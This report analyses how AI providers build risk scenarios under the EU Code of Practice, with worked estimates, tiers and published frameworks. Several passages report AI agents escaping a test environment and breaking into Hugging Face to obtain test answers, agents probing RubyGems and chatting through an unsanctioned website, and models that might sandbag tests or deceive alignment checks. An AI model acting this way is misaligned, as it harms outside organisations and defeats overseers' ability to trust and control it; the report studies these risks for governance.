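The team tested the procedure on one of its nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small companies. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. For each of the scenario's ten factors, each expert made five estimates, one per benchmark task, and gave ranges and reasons for all 50. The experts revised their estimates after an online workshop, where forecasters with strong track records led the discussion.

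The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no such limit. They also disagreed more about quantities as the imagined AI became more capable. This is a serious limitation because providers most need to assess the most capable models.

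The researchers also checked whether experts whose estimates were far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as they arguably should if the others know as much as they do. The correlation between distance from the average and width of range averaged 0.38, but varied from 0.08, which is practically none, to 0.8. One expert's estimate for attackers with AI was only a third of the baseline without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for all five tasks, regardless of difficulty.

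The procedure can take experts up to a month of part-time work for a single scenario, and few people know both AI and the field in question. The researchers therefore also had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. In the ransomware scenario, the model's probability estimates were within 6% of the human estimates on average and never more than 15% away. But its estimates of quantities were often lower than the human ones, by up to 70%.

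An error like that can make the overall estimate badly wrong even if the model gets everything else right. Suppose a language model judged all three probabilities in the fraud example correctly but put the number of attempts 70% too low, at 600 instead of 2,000. The expected loss would be €14.4 million instead of €48 million. That is below the €20 million loss before AI, so the provider would wrongly conclude that AI had reduced losses from fraud. In the actual study, the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were in some cases more than ten times the language model's.

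The language model also sometimes predicted that an AI able to solve harder tasks would help attackers less, which makes little sense because the researchers had specified that the AI could solve all the easier tasks too. The human estimates may also be wrong, since all nine volunteers could err in the same direction. The agreement on probabilities therefore shows only that a language model can reproduce what some experts think.

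Jackson and colleagues also worry that estimates from language models are circular, because the tool measuring the risk is the same kind of system as the one being assessed. A provider that used its own model to estimate the risk from its own model would have a conflict of interest as well. Language models seem useful for identifying which steps matter most and where experts should spend their time, but a provider shouldn't rely on them alone when a release depends on the estimate.

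Murray and colleagues also advise against using any of their exact numbers for decisions at this stage. They published the numbers so that critics could say which estimate they disagreed with and why, which is much harder with a verdict such as "moderate risk".

### When more detail makes an estimate worse

Every added step needs another estimate, and small errors in the estimates multiply. Suppose each of the three probabilities in the fraud example could be too high or too low by a factor of 1.5. If all the errors went in the same direction, the true loss could be anywhere from about €14 million to €162 million. With ten steps, the same errors could multiply to a factor of about 58 in either direction. Errors often partly cancel out, but not if the experts are too optimistic about everything. Some experts at the workshop that Jackson and colleagues report on therefore doubted that complex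 models are worthwhile with today's data, and warned of a false sense of accuracy.

More detail can also make a risk look smaller than it is. Suppose the provider adds a step in which the gang builds a fake website for the supplier, and estimates that half the gangs can do this. The expected loss falls from €48 million to €24 million. But a gang can carry out the fraud by email alone, so the lower estimate is wrong. A provider that wanted a low estimate could keep adding plausible-sounding steps until it got one. Murray and colleagues guard against this by leaving out steps that are useful to an attacker but not necessary, and steps that could fail only for a reason they have already counted.

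Dependence between the parameters is a harder problem. The value of any parameter might affect the value of any other, so five parameters form 10 pairs to consider and ten form 45. Jackson and colleagues note that most current models ignore these dependencies, though an AI system that is good at one step of an attack will often be good at the others too.

The effect can be large. In the baseline without AI, 50% of employees believed the emails and 40% of those approved the payment. Suppose the provider's experts had instead estimated the two percentages separately, as averages across all gangs. If half the gangs are skilled, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.7 for the two steps, and half are clumsy, with 0.2 and 0.1, the averages are 0.5 and 0.4. Multiplying the averages gives a 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 chance of getting through both steps, but the actual chance is (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1) ÷ 2 = 0.29.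 The expected loss is therefore €29 million instead of €20 million.

Murray's team avoids this mistake by asking experts to assume that the earlier steps have succeeded. In this example, the experts would have to answer 58% for the approval step, because most of the gangs that get that far are the skilled ones. But the team's calculations leave out a connection that the team itself mentions, which is that more criminals would probably try an attack if it worked more often. Suppose the provider thinks it equally likely that there will be 1,000 attempts with a success rate of 1.2% or 3,000 attempts with a rate of 3.6%. The averages are still 2,000 attempts and 2.4%, but the expected loss is €60 million, not €48 million.

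Data are scarce even for ordinary cybercrime. Murray and colleagues explain that attackers don't publish their failures and companies often hide successful attacks to protect their reputation. Researchers therefore rarely know what share of attempts succeed at a given step, though they need that figure to build a detailed model.

Detailed scenarios also go out of date quickly. Jackson and colleagues report that in early 2025, a criminal with limited skills used an AI coding agent to extort data from 17 organisations in a month, while still directing the work. By November, Anthropic had found a Chinese state-sponsored group whose AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign. A provider that had written a ten-page scenario with a human decision at every step would have had to rewrite most of it within the year, while a one-page version might have needed only a few changes.

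Detail also makes a leak more dangerous. Someone who obtained a model of a biological attack with a probability for each step could learn where attackers usually fail, and perhaps how to get past that step. This is a good reason to restrict who can read the scenario, but not necessarily to analyse the risk less thoroughly. Participants in the workshop pointed out that the structure of a risk model is often more useful to outsiders than its numbers, which are more sensitive and harder to apply elsewhere.

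Most of these objections concern the numbers, so they are much weaker against a causal chain that has none. For numerical models, Murray and colleagues sensibly suggest not splitting a step further when choosing its parts would add more error than letting experts judge it as a whole. This often happens when there are data on the step's outcome but not on how it comes about. For example, if banks know that 10% of false payments get through, the provider gains little by separately estimating how often software, staff and customers miss them. It should split the step only if AI would affect the software and the staff differently.

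### Bayesian networks as an alternative

Jackson and colleagues propose putting less detail into individual attacks and more into the connections between the factors that many attacks share. They use Bayesian networks, which are diagrams with arrows showing which uncertain quantities influence others. Each quantity has a probability for each of its possible states. For example, how independently an AI model can work might influence how easily criminals can scale up their attacks.

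Such a network is easy to update. Suppose a provider thinks there is a 20% chance that its model is very good at impersonation. The provider runs a test that 90% of very good models would pass, along with 30% of the others. If the model passes, the probability rises to (0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3), or about 43%. The network then automatically updates the probability of everything that depends on impersonation, including other frauds and phishing.

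A provider can also work backward by assuming that the risk has become intolerable and seeing which causes would then be most likely. This helps it decide what to monitor. Jackson's team argues that because each factor is linked to several scenarios, the scenarios don't have to be perfect from the start.

Murray's team also represents its scenarios as Bayesian networks, so its approach differs from that of Jackson's team mainly in what the networks describe. Murray's team follows one type of attack from beginning to end and estimates the loss in dollars. Jackson's team wants to combine capabilities, attackers and defences to estimate the probability that the overall risk has crossed a threshold, with possible results such as "low", "high" or "intolerable".

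Adding detail to the broader network means estimating many more probabilities. If a quantity depends on three others that can each be low, medium or high, someone has to estimate its probabilities for 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations. A fourth influence raises this to 81. Standard networks also can't contain loops, but real attacks have many. For example, if fraud losses rise, banks tighten their checks, gangs change their methods and banks respond again.

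Experts would have to supply many of the numbers, so the approach doesn't avoid the shortage of data either. Jackson and colleagues accept this and add that even precise figures wouldn't settle which risks are intolerable, because society must decide that. Murray's method seems better suited to Measure 3.3, since providers must base their modelling on scenarios. A network could then help connect the scenarios, especially where the same ability matters in several.

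### How much detail each risk can support

Cyber offence is the easiest of the four specified risks to describe in detail. The MITRE ATT&CK catalogue lists 14 tactics, such as getting into a network or stealing passwords, that analysts can use as steps in a scenario, and evaluators can automatically check whether an AI model has broken into a test system. Jackson and colleagues know of no equivalent catalogue for CBRN, manipulation or loss of control. Even in cyber offence, Murray's team describes state hackers' methods in less detail than ordinary criminals', because outsiders often don't know how state hackers work.

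A CBRN attack can also be broken into steps, but there have been few attacks to learn from. Murray and colleagues note that the recent absence of biological attacks sets an upper limit on the baseline rate. If nobody had carried out a certain kind of attack in 30 years, for example, a true rate of one every five years would be very unlikely, because about six attacks should have happened. That limit doesn't show how much risk AI will add. There may also be fewer experts in both biology and AI than in both cybersecurity and AI. A provider can probably defend no more than a detailed causal chain with broad bands of probability, and it would have to keep much of that chain secret.

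The Signatory Taskforce is a forum in which the AI Office and the companies that signed the Code discuss how to apply it. Its meeting on 27 March 2026 covered forecasts of future capabilities and harmful manipulation scenarios, according to *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, a report by CADE, a civil society project on digital policy. Participants discussed scenarios as a central part of risk assessment and the need for evaluations to reflect the conditions in those scenarios. Transluce, a non-profit AI research lab, suggested sorting manipulation scenarios by the context in which people are exposed to the influence.

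Context matters because the same model can influence people in different ways. In one invented scenario, a lonely man talks to an AI companion every evening for six months, and it gradually turns him against voting. In another, a million people each read one AI-written comment under a news article. A test that measures how far a single message changes people's opinions would suit the comments but reveal little about the companion's influence. The provider therefore has to specify who is exposed, for how long, and whether they know they are dealing with an AI before choosing a test. This advice comes from a discussion at a meeting, which doesn't bind anyone as formal guidance might, but it follows from the purpose of the scenarios.

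Probabilities are harder to justify for manipulation. Researchers can measure whether a conversation changes someone's opinion, but it is much harder to find out whether that person then votes differently, and harder still to value the damage to an election. Some of the missing evidence may come from data on how people use models. The AI Office discussed how such data could complement pre-release tests at a later Taskforce meeting on 17 July 2026, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. The data could show, for instance, how many people talk to a model for hours every day. Until it is available, it seems more honest to give a causal chain with detailed conditions and a verbal estimate than a figure in euros.

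Murray and colleagues believe their method can be extended to all four risks, because each involves an actor, a series of steps and a measurable harm. Their argument is least convincing for loss of control. There is no baseline to measure uplift against, since people can't lose control of an AI model that doesn't exist. The actor may also be the model itself, and a model willing to deceive its developers at one step will probably do so at the next, so the probabilities of the steps are closely connected.

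The tests may be unreliable for the same reason. A model that deliberately underperformed would make every estimate based on those tests too low. Murray's team expects that once its risk models include the probability that tests understate a model's abilities, deliberately or not, that probability will outweigh any other parameter. Adding steps to the scenario wouldn't correct the low estimates. For loss of control, a provider would do better to describe the surrounding conditions in detail, such as which computers the model can reach, who reviews its work and how quickly somebody could shut it down. The provider can check all of these without trusting the model's test results.

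## How scenarios feed later decisions and records

The Code sets no number or template for scenarios, but it requires several later tasks that depend on them. As a practical test, a set of scenarios is too thin if the provider can't use it to carry out every one of those tasks.

The test follows from the duty's purpose, since Commitment 2 links scenarios to the later analysis and the decision on whether risks are acceptable. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) similarly interprets Measure 2.2 as a duty to anticipate how risks could appear in the real world and to inform later safeguards.

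| Later task | What the provider needs from its scenarios | A sign that the set is too thin |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating the model (Appendix 3.2) | The skills and tools of people who might misuse it | Evaluators don't know whether to imitate a beginner or an experienced team |
| Modelling the risk (Measure 3.3) | A starting point for each important pathway | Modellers have to invent the attacker and target themselves |
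| Deciding on acceptability (Measure 4.1) | A link between the model's abilities and harm | Nobody can explain why a risk tier begins where it does |
| Testing safeguards (Appendix 3.3) | The steps at which a safeguard has to work | Every test is about refusals, though some harms involve no request to refuse |
| Comparing a new model with an old one (Appendix 2.2) | Enough detail to notice a change | Every new danger seems to fit an old scenario |
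| Updating the Model Report (Measure 7.6) | The assumptions behind the decision | Nobody can tell whether an incident contradicts them |

The test is better at exposing vague scenarios than missing ones. If a provider has never thought of an attack on the electricity grid, its staff can complete all six tasks for its hospital scenarios without noticing the omission. The test can therefore show that a set of scenarios is inadequate, but it can't rule out large gaps.

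### From a scenario to a decision on release

The invented hospital scenario, in which criminals use a model to lock patient records, shows how the decision under Measure 4.1 works. The provider first needs systemic risk tiers for cyber offence. Samwald and colleagues require at least one tier that the model has not reached. A model might reach tier 1 if it can exploit known flaws, and tier 2 if it helps beginners find and exploit unknown ones. The provider's Framework must also outline the safeguards each tier would require.

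A scenario describes how harm comes about, which depends on more than the model capabilities that define a tier, so the estimated risk and the tier can change separately. The earlier risk model multiplied ten groups a year by the shares that get past the refusals (50%), find a flaw (20%), exploit it (50%) and strike before a fix (40%), which gave 0.2 attacks a year. Only the shares that find and exploit a flaw depend directly on the model's hacking ability. If software makers became slower and 80% of the groups struck before a fix, the number of attacks would double to 0.4 a year. If better refusals instead let only 5% of groups through, it would fall to 0.02. The model would stay in the same tier in both cases.

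Providers still have good reasons to base tiers on capabilities. They can measure capabilities before release and repeat the test on the next model, whereas they can only guess how many criminals will try to misuse the model. But Measure 4.1 also requires providers to justify why their tiers keep the risk acceptable, which is hard to do without scenarios.

Suppose the provider would accept at most 0.3 attacks a year in the hospital scenario. If *p* is the chance that a group both finds a flaw and exploits it, the expected number of attacks is 10 × 0.5 × *p* × 0.4, or 2*p*. The limit is therefore *p* = 15%, and the next tier should begin at the test result that experts associate with that figure. The current model, at 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%, is below this limit. With the slower fixes, however, the expected number of attacks would be 4*p* and the limit would fall to 7.5%, so the same model would exceed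 it.

A tier is therefore only as reliable as the scenario's other assumptions. Measure 7.2 partly addresses this by requiring the Model Report to include the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the provider's justification would fail. In this example, the justification fails once more than 60% of groups strike before a fix. A provider with only a one-line scenario about "attacks on hospitals" would have no such condition to report.

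The provider must also leave a safety margin for improvements in the model after the assessment, errors in the assessment and safeguards that fail. Suppose its evaluators estimate *p* at 10%, but think determined criminals could get a fifth more out of the model than they did, which raises *p* to 12%. If better software tools are likely to raise it by another quarter over the next few months, *p* reaches the 15% limit. If a new trick then let 60% of groups past the refusals instead of 50%, the expected number of attacks would rise to 0.36. The provider should therefore add safeguards before release, even though its best estimate was comfortably acceptable. The Code again requires only an "appropriate" margin, without fixing its size.

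Tiers fit some other risks less well. Loss of control depends heavily on a model's tendencies, and a provider may add these to its tiers. For a risk outside the four specified ones, such as biased hiring, the provider can use a different criterion if tiers aren't suitable. It could take one directly from the scenario, such as the number of qualified applicants employers wrongly reject.

### When a competitor has already released a dangerous model

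Some providers' Frameworks contain "marginal-risk" clauses, which cover cases where a company might push ahead with more capable models because competitors are deploying potentially unsafe ones. The AI Office and the signatories discussed these clauses at the fourth Signatory Taskforce meeting on 17 July 2026. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, the AI Office said providers should use the clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. A German news article, *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, adds that the Office tied them to strict requirements on evidence and procedure.

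The hospital figures show why the Office might be wary. If a rival sells an equally capable model that never refuses, all ten groups can use it, which leads to 10 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4 attacks a year. If the provider then drops its refusals, the same ten groups gain a second tool, but the number of attacks may stay at 0.4. The provider could honestly report that its model adds almost nothing, and the rival could say the same about its model. Neither would take responsibility for the 0.392 attacks a year that the two models together add to the 0.008 that would happen without AI.

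Measure 4.1 doesn't list competitors' behaviour as a reason to accept a risk. A provider that gives this reason anyway would need quite detailed scenarios, because the argument holds only if the same attackers could use the rival's model for the same steps. It fails if the rival sells only to vetted companies, or if the rival's model can find flaws but not exploit them. The provider would also have to check the argument for each scenario, since a rival's model might be just as dangerous in cyberattacks but much less so in biology.

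### The exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models

A provider can skip some of the work on a new model if the model is no more dangerous than an older one. Appendix 2.2 allows this separately for each systemic risk, under three conditions:

- After identifying the risks, the provider doesn't reasonably foresee any "materially different" scenario for the new model.
- The new model scores no higher than the old one on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or small gains that don't materially increase the risk.
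- There are no known differences between the models, such as new tools or weaker safeguards, that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and no other reason to expect one.

The older model must qualify as a "safe reference model". It must normally have gone through the full assessment with an acceptable result, and the provider must know in detail how it works.

For the risk in question, the exemption frees the provider from having to bring in independent evaluators before release or give outside researchers free access for testing afterwards. If the new model qualifies for every identified risk, the provider can also skip the six-monthly updates of its Model Report.

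This gives providers a reason to write broad scenarios. Suppose the scenario for last year's model was "criminals use the model to attack critical services". This year, the provider sells a model with the same benchmark scores, but as an agent that maintains hospital networks. Criminals could now trick an agent that already has administrator access instead of breaking in. The provider could claim that the old scenario already covers this. If the old scenario had described five criminals who find a flaw in remote-access software, the difference would be obvious.

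The wording of Appendix 2.2 limits this trick. The condition concerns what the provider reasonably foresees for the new model, and a vague sentence about the old model doesn't make a new danger less foreseeable. The agent's network access would also probably count as a relevant difference under the third condition. The provider has to justify its use of the exemption in the Model Report, where the AI Office can examine the reasoning. Because new flagship models usually beat their predecessors on benchmarks, the exemption will mostly help smaller or cheaper models.

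"Materially different" could sensibly be read to mean that the provider would need a new test, a new safeguard or a clearly different estimate to deal with the scenario. The hijacked agent would count under this reading, but a scenario that only changed the city would not.

A model that was on the market before the Code's safety chapter appeared in July 2025 can serve as a reference without a full assessment. Its provider may never have written scenarios for it, and would then have to write some retrospectively to make an honest comparison. A reference model can lose its status, for instance after an incident that casts doubt on its safety. The provider then has six months to find another reference model or complete all the work it skipped.

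### What the AI Office receives

Measure 7.3 requires the Model Report's account of risk assessment to include how the provider identified its risks, its assumptions about how people will use the model, the results of its risk modelling, its risk estimates and all relevant evaluation results. The measure doesn't list the scenarios as a separate item.

The better reading of Measure 7.3 is that the Model Report must at least describe the scenarios, though a summary may be enough. The measure begins with a general duty to describe the results of identifying and analysing the risks, along with anything that helps to explain them. Scenarios are among those results, because developing them is one of the two parts of risk identification under Commitment 2. The list that follows the general duty is only a minimum, because of the Code's special definition of "including". In practice, the AI Office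 would also struggle to understand a modelling result such as "0.2 attacks a year" without knowing who attacks whom.

In the version of the report for the AI Office, Measure 7.7 permits only redactions that national security laws require. The provider can't black out a sensitive biological scenario just because it is a trade secret or would embarrass the company, but it can send the report through a secure channel.

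More detailed records stay with the provider until the AI Office asks for them. Measure 10.1 requires the provider to keep track of its processes, measures and key decisions in risk assessment. They don't have to be in one place, and the provider may compile them after a request. Choosing nine scenarios from sixty candidates is surely a key decision, because it determines which harms the provider estimates. A well-prepared provider should therefore be able to produce:

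- the current scenarios for each risk, along with earlier versions and their dates;
- the main candidates it rejected or merged, and its reasons;
- the methods, sources and experts it used;
- the tests, estimates and safeguards that rely on each scenario;
- the assumptions that would change its decision if they turned out to be wrong.

The Code doesn't prescribe these items, but a spreadsheet with a few pages of explanation could cover most of them. Reconstructing them months later would be much harder, especially the reasons for rejecting a scenario. The AI Office could realistically request such records. After the hacking incidents of summer 2026, it decided that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered were insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

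It is less clear how long the provider must keep these records. Measure 10.1 sets a period of ten years after release, but the rule directly follows a list of other documents, such as descriptions of the model's architecture and evaluations, so it may not cover scenarios. A cautious provider would keep its scenarios for ten years too.

### When a provider has to revise its scenarios

Under Measure 7.6, a provider must update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risk. For example, a condition it named in advance may have come true, such as the slower software fixes in the hospital scenario. The model may also have changed through further training or new tools, or people may be using it differently. Other grounds are serious incidents, near misses, and new test methods that suggest the old assessment was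 materially wrong.

For its most capable models, a provider normally has to update the report at least every six months, even if none of this has happened. Exceptions apply if, for instance, the model's capabilities, tendencies and means of acting haven't changed since the last report, or the provider will release a more capable model within a month.

Both kinds of update require a new full assessment, which includes the scenarios. The provider can keep scenarios that still fit, but it has to check them. If the provider deliberately changes a model, for example by giving the model access to hospital software, it must finish the assessment before customers get the new version. For other triggers, it has a "reasonable amount of time". Each update comes with a log of what the provider changed and why, so the AI Office could notice if a provider's scenarios stayed the same through several generations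 of models.

Some of the evidence for revisions will come from data on real-world use, the other safety topic of the July 2026 Taskforce meeting. According to the German article, such data can be used in several steps of the assessment. Suppose a provider assumed that hospitals use its model only to draft letters, then learns from its data that hundreds of them let it manage their backups. The provider would need a scenario in which the model deletes or damages those backups, even if no hospital had yet lost any.

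A provider's usage data don't cover people who download a model and run it on their own computers, and criminals may split a suspicious task across many accounts to avoid detection. The data also can't reveal a kind of misuse that nobody has tried yet.

Incident reports are also useful because they resemble scenarios. Under Measure 9.2, a provider has to report the chain of events that led to the harm and analyse its root cause. It can then compare that chain with its scenarios and see where they differ. Christoph (2026), in *The EU's Real AI Leverage Is Making Compliance the Path of Least Resistance*, argues more broadly that incident reports show where evaluations and documentation fell short, so companies and regulators can correct them.

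### The Hugging Face intrusion as a test case

Providers can compare their scenarios with a real incident from July 2026. According to OpenAI (2026), the company was testing the hacking abilities of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that it never intended to release. It had reduced their refusals and switched off its usual filters to measure their full abilities. An agent system running on these models escaped from the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems to find the test answers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets.

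Soares reported that experts saw the event as an example of both loss of control and cyberattack. But a provider with a reasonable set of scenarios for both risks could have missed it. Cyber scenarios usually begin with a person who wants to do harm, as do all nine in the study by Murray and colleagues. Many loss-of-control scenarios involve a model that seeks power or resists shutdown. In this event, OpenAI's models seem to have been trying only to get a good test result.

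The functional test helps a provider decide whether such an event calls for a new scenario. Refusals and filters, the main safeguards in a typical misuse scenario, were off on purpose, and customer checks did not apply because there was no customer. The outcome depended on how well OpenAI had isolated the test environment and how quickly somebody acted on warnings. If none of a provider's scenarios would have led it to examine those two things, it needs a new one in which a model under test breaks out and attacks an outside organisation. If it already had such a scenario, it could revise the likelihood and the harm.

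The event also affects scenarios about human attackers. OpenAI concluded that hacking abilities seen in tests carry over to real systems, which is a reason to raise some estimates. In its later technical report, OpenAI lists as one lesson that attackers may adopt groups of autonomous agents. Küsters's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* likewise describes many copies of the models sharing what they found, rather than a single rogue agent. In the hospital scenario, one criminal with fifty agents might now replace the five criminals, and the number of attempts would no longer depend much on the number of people.

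OpenAI had reasons to revise its scenarios before July. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal team saw models reach the open internet from their test environment in late May, and that an alert in June didn't stop the evaluation. The Code defines a near miss as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Unplanned internet access for a model with strong hacking skills seems to fit that definition well.

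A signatory would have difficulty arguing that a break-in at a company isn't necessarily a "serious incident", because the Code's reporting deadlines expressly include serious cybersecurity breaches. The argument would rest on the Act's definition, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes and which covers outcomes such as death, serious harm to health or property, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

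Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act applies to tests before a model's release. Küsters thinks the incident probably falls outside the reporting rules because Article 2(8) exempts such testing. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue that OpenAI had to report this incident but might not have to report future ones. A Commission official thinks the Act can apply if a model breaks out and affects the EU market, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, which cites Euronews.

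This dispute matters less for scenarios than for reporting. Signatories have agreed to assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development, and a near miss can trigger a revision even if nobody has a duty to report it. Incidents with "similar" models, including competitors' models, can also trigger one. Hardwareluxx reports that after the OpenAI incident, Anthropic searched more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems. Any other provider that gives capable agents hacking tests would have good reason to do the same and to check whether its scenarios include such a case.

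Not every incident needs its own scenario. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* describes two lesser incidents that OpenAI had not formally reported. In one, independent researchers said that OpenAI's agents had targeted the software registry RubyGems in May and tried to exploit a flaw. OpenAI said it could not confirm this. In the other, agents used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum. A scenario about agents that leave their test environment could cover the RubyGems incident. The website incident did less obvious damage, but a provider whose scenarios all involved a single agent would learn more from it, because the agents were communicating through a channel nobody had set up for them.

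## What developers have published and how outsiders have graded it

A company that defends its scenarios as "best practice" has to point to a practice that other providers accept, and outsiders can judge that only from published documents. OpenAI describes a process for developing scenarios but doesn't publish the scenarios. Anthropic publishes pathways to harm for one of its main risks and argues that it has considered enough of them. These practices are quite different, and neither includes a number of scenarios that other companies could adopt.

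### OpenAI's risk tiers

OpenAI said in *A primer on the EU AI Act* that it would sign the Code and use it to demonstrate compliance. The main public result is OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, a 20-page summary of the Safety and Security Framework that the Code requires. The document also serves as the company's framework under a Californian law on frontier AI. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the document applies relevant parts of the company's older Preparedness Framework to specific legal obligations.

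OpenAI says it has structured processes for developing "risk scenarios and threat models", and that its evaluations test the scenarios these processes produce. The Code calls for this link between scenarios and tests. But a reader can't tell how many scenarios there are, what happens in them, or which test covers which scenario.

Most of the published detail is in the risk tiers. For cyber offence, a tier 1 model gives roughly the same help as public sources, or assists with known attack methods. A tier 2 model removes bottlenecks for small organisations, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A tier 3 model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given a general goal.

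Tier 2 describes the attacker and the target only roughly, so it fits many different events. A small gang that locks hospital records and a small firm that steals a rival's designs could both fit the same tier 2 model. The two cases would differ in the number of victims, the damage and the useful safeguards, and OpenAI would need scenarios to tell them apart.

The second, more specific CBRN tier covers models that give people with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. The fixed baseline stops a company from treating each small increase as harmless because the previous model was nearly as dangerous. Suppose a novice had a 1% chance of success in 2021, and three successive generations of models each raised it by two percentage points, bringing it to 7%. The third model adds only two points compared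 with its predecessor, but six compared with 2021.

OpenAI concentrates on biological and chemical weapons and is still developing threat models for nuclear and radiological ones. It points out that much of the necessary nuclear knowledge is classified and that an attacker would also need fissile material and special equipment. These are good reasons to write fewer nuclear scenarios, but they apply less to radiological weapons, which can spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion.

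Harmful manipulation is the clearest gap. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three specified risks, but says its approach to manipulation is at an early stage and lists no tiers for it. The Code requires both an estimate and tiers for all four. The confidential version may contain more, but confidentiality doesn't fully explain the gap, because OpenAI is describing what it currently does, not just what it publishes.

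The company argues that monitoring after release often addresses manipulation better than tests before release. That is plausible for influence operations, which may only become visible once many accounts post similar messages. But monitoring can't inform the decision to release the model, and the people doing it still need scenarios to know what to look for. For example, a system that searches for coordinated political posts would probably miss an AI companion that gradually turns one lonely user against voting.

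OpenAI's definition of systemic risk also favours sudden disasters. It includes, but isn't limited to, risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. A manipulated election might not reach either figure, and a small fraud wouldn't, even if it were one of thousands. A team that used the two figures to screen scenarios would discard many about gradual harm.

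The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face fits OpenAI's definition of loss of control, which covers a model that evades its developer's controls. But it is unclear whether the Framework covered the unreleased research model involved, because it applies to models used only inside the company "in some cases". OpenAI's listed security measures include running models in isolated environments with restricted outbound connections by default. A scenario in which that isolation fails would have directly tested the assumption that it holds, but the public tiers describe what a model can do and include no such scenario.

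On 31 July, two days before enforcement began, OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) gave a broader account of how the company's work supports the Code. It cited OpenAI's pre-release testing, outside red-teamers, published system cards (reports on a model's tests and safeguards) and two governance frameworks. Its main practical example was cybersecurity, where OpenAI gives vetted defenders access to its strongest cyber models and works with EU and national agencies. The account shows that OpenAI does many of the things a provider needs to do, but it doesn't mention risk scenarios, so a competitor can't use it to decide how many to write.

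### Anthropic's pathways

Anthropic's most detailed public risk analysis is in a series of risk reports. The February *Risk Report* (2026) had a threat model in its section on sabotage by an AI model, but no separate heading for pathways. The *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April for the model Claude Mythos Preview, had a section on "specific pathways". The August *Risk Report* (2026) also has such a section, along with separate risk assessments for the pathways.

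The August report is 186 pages long and covers three threat models: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a blog post about the report, describes the misalignment model as more formal than the other two.

Anthropic builds the misalignment argument from eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely. It separates internal from external use and reversible from irreversible threats, rather like the grid of attackers and targets described earlier.

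Claim 7 is that "threat modeling is sufficient". The whole argument depends on it, because a missing pathway could make the estimated risk too low. The claim takes up two or three pages (63–65). Companies rarely defend the completeness of their list of pathways as a separate claim, and doing so gives critics something specific to challenge.

A list of separate arguments can look stronger than it is, as in Anthropic's case that hidden, pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". Anthropic bases this conclusion on four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experience with deliberately hostile training, how it trained the models in question, and its alignment tests. It says each line shows only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

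Suppose someone starts with a 20% probability of such misalignment, or odds of 1 to 4, and each of four lines of evidence would halve the odds on its own. If the four are independent, the odds fall to 1 to 64, a probability of about 1.5%. But if a deceptive model could produce all four reassuring results, the last three add almost nothing, and the odds stay near 1 to 8, or about 11%. These figures are invented, but the dependence between pieces of evidence matters just as much when a company uses words instead of numbers.

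According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog summary, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" between February and August. It also retroactively worsened its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, after disclosing a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier (an automated filter). A developer can therefore list a pathway and still get the estimate for it badly wrong. If a scenario assumes that a filter stops 95% of dangerous requests, twenty times as many get through when the filter is missing.

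The August report has no threat model for cyber offence or harmful manipulation, but this doesn't show that Anthropic lacks scenarios for them, because the risk reports fall under its own safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and it has a separate "frontier compliance framework". *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, recounts that the critic Nathan Calvin called that framework weaker than the policy and objected that it has no binding provisions on models used inside the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended it as necessary for flexibility. If Calvin is right, Anthropic's most informative public analysis, much of which concerns internal use, goes beyond what its compliance framework requires.

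### A template with numbered scenarios

The most explicit published scenarios come from outside the companies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and companies' risk assessments, wrote the *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* as a sample that developers could adapt. The April 2025 version followed the Code's third draft, which still required at least one scenario per risk. That version of the framework gives six scenarios for cyber offence, two for CBRN and four for automated AI research, among others. METR doesn't present the document as its ideal framework, and nobody has reviewed it for legal compliance.

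In one of the cyber scenarios, an AI system scouts a power grid's networks, finds weaknesses and attacks several substations at once. The attack "causes prolonged outages (>1 week) across major population centers" and at least $10 billion in economic damage.

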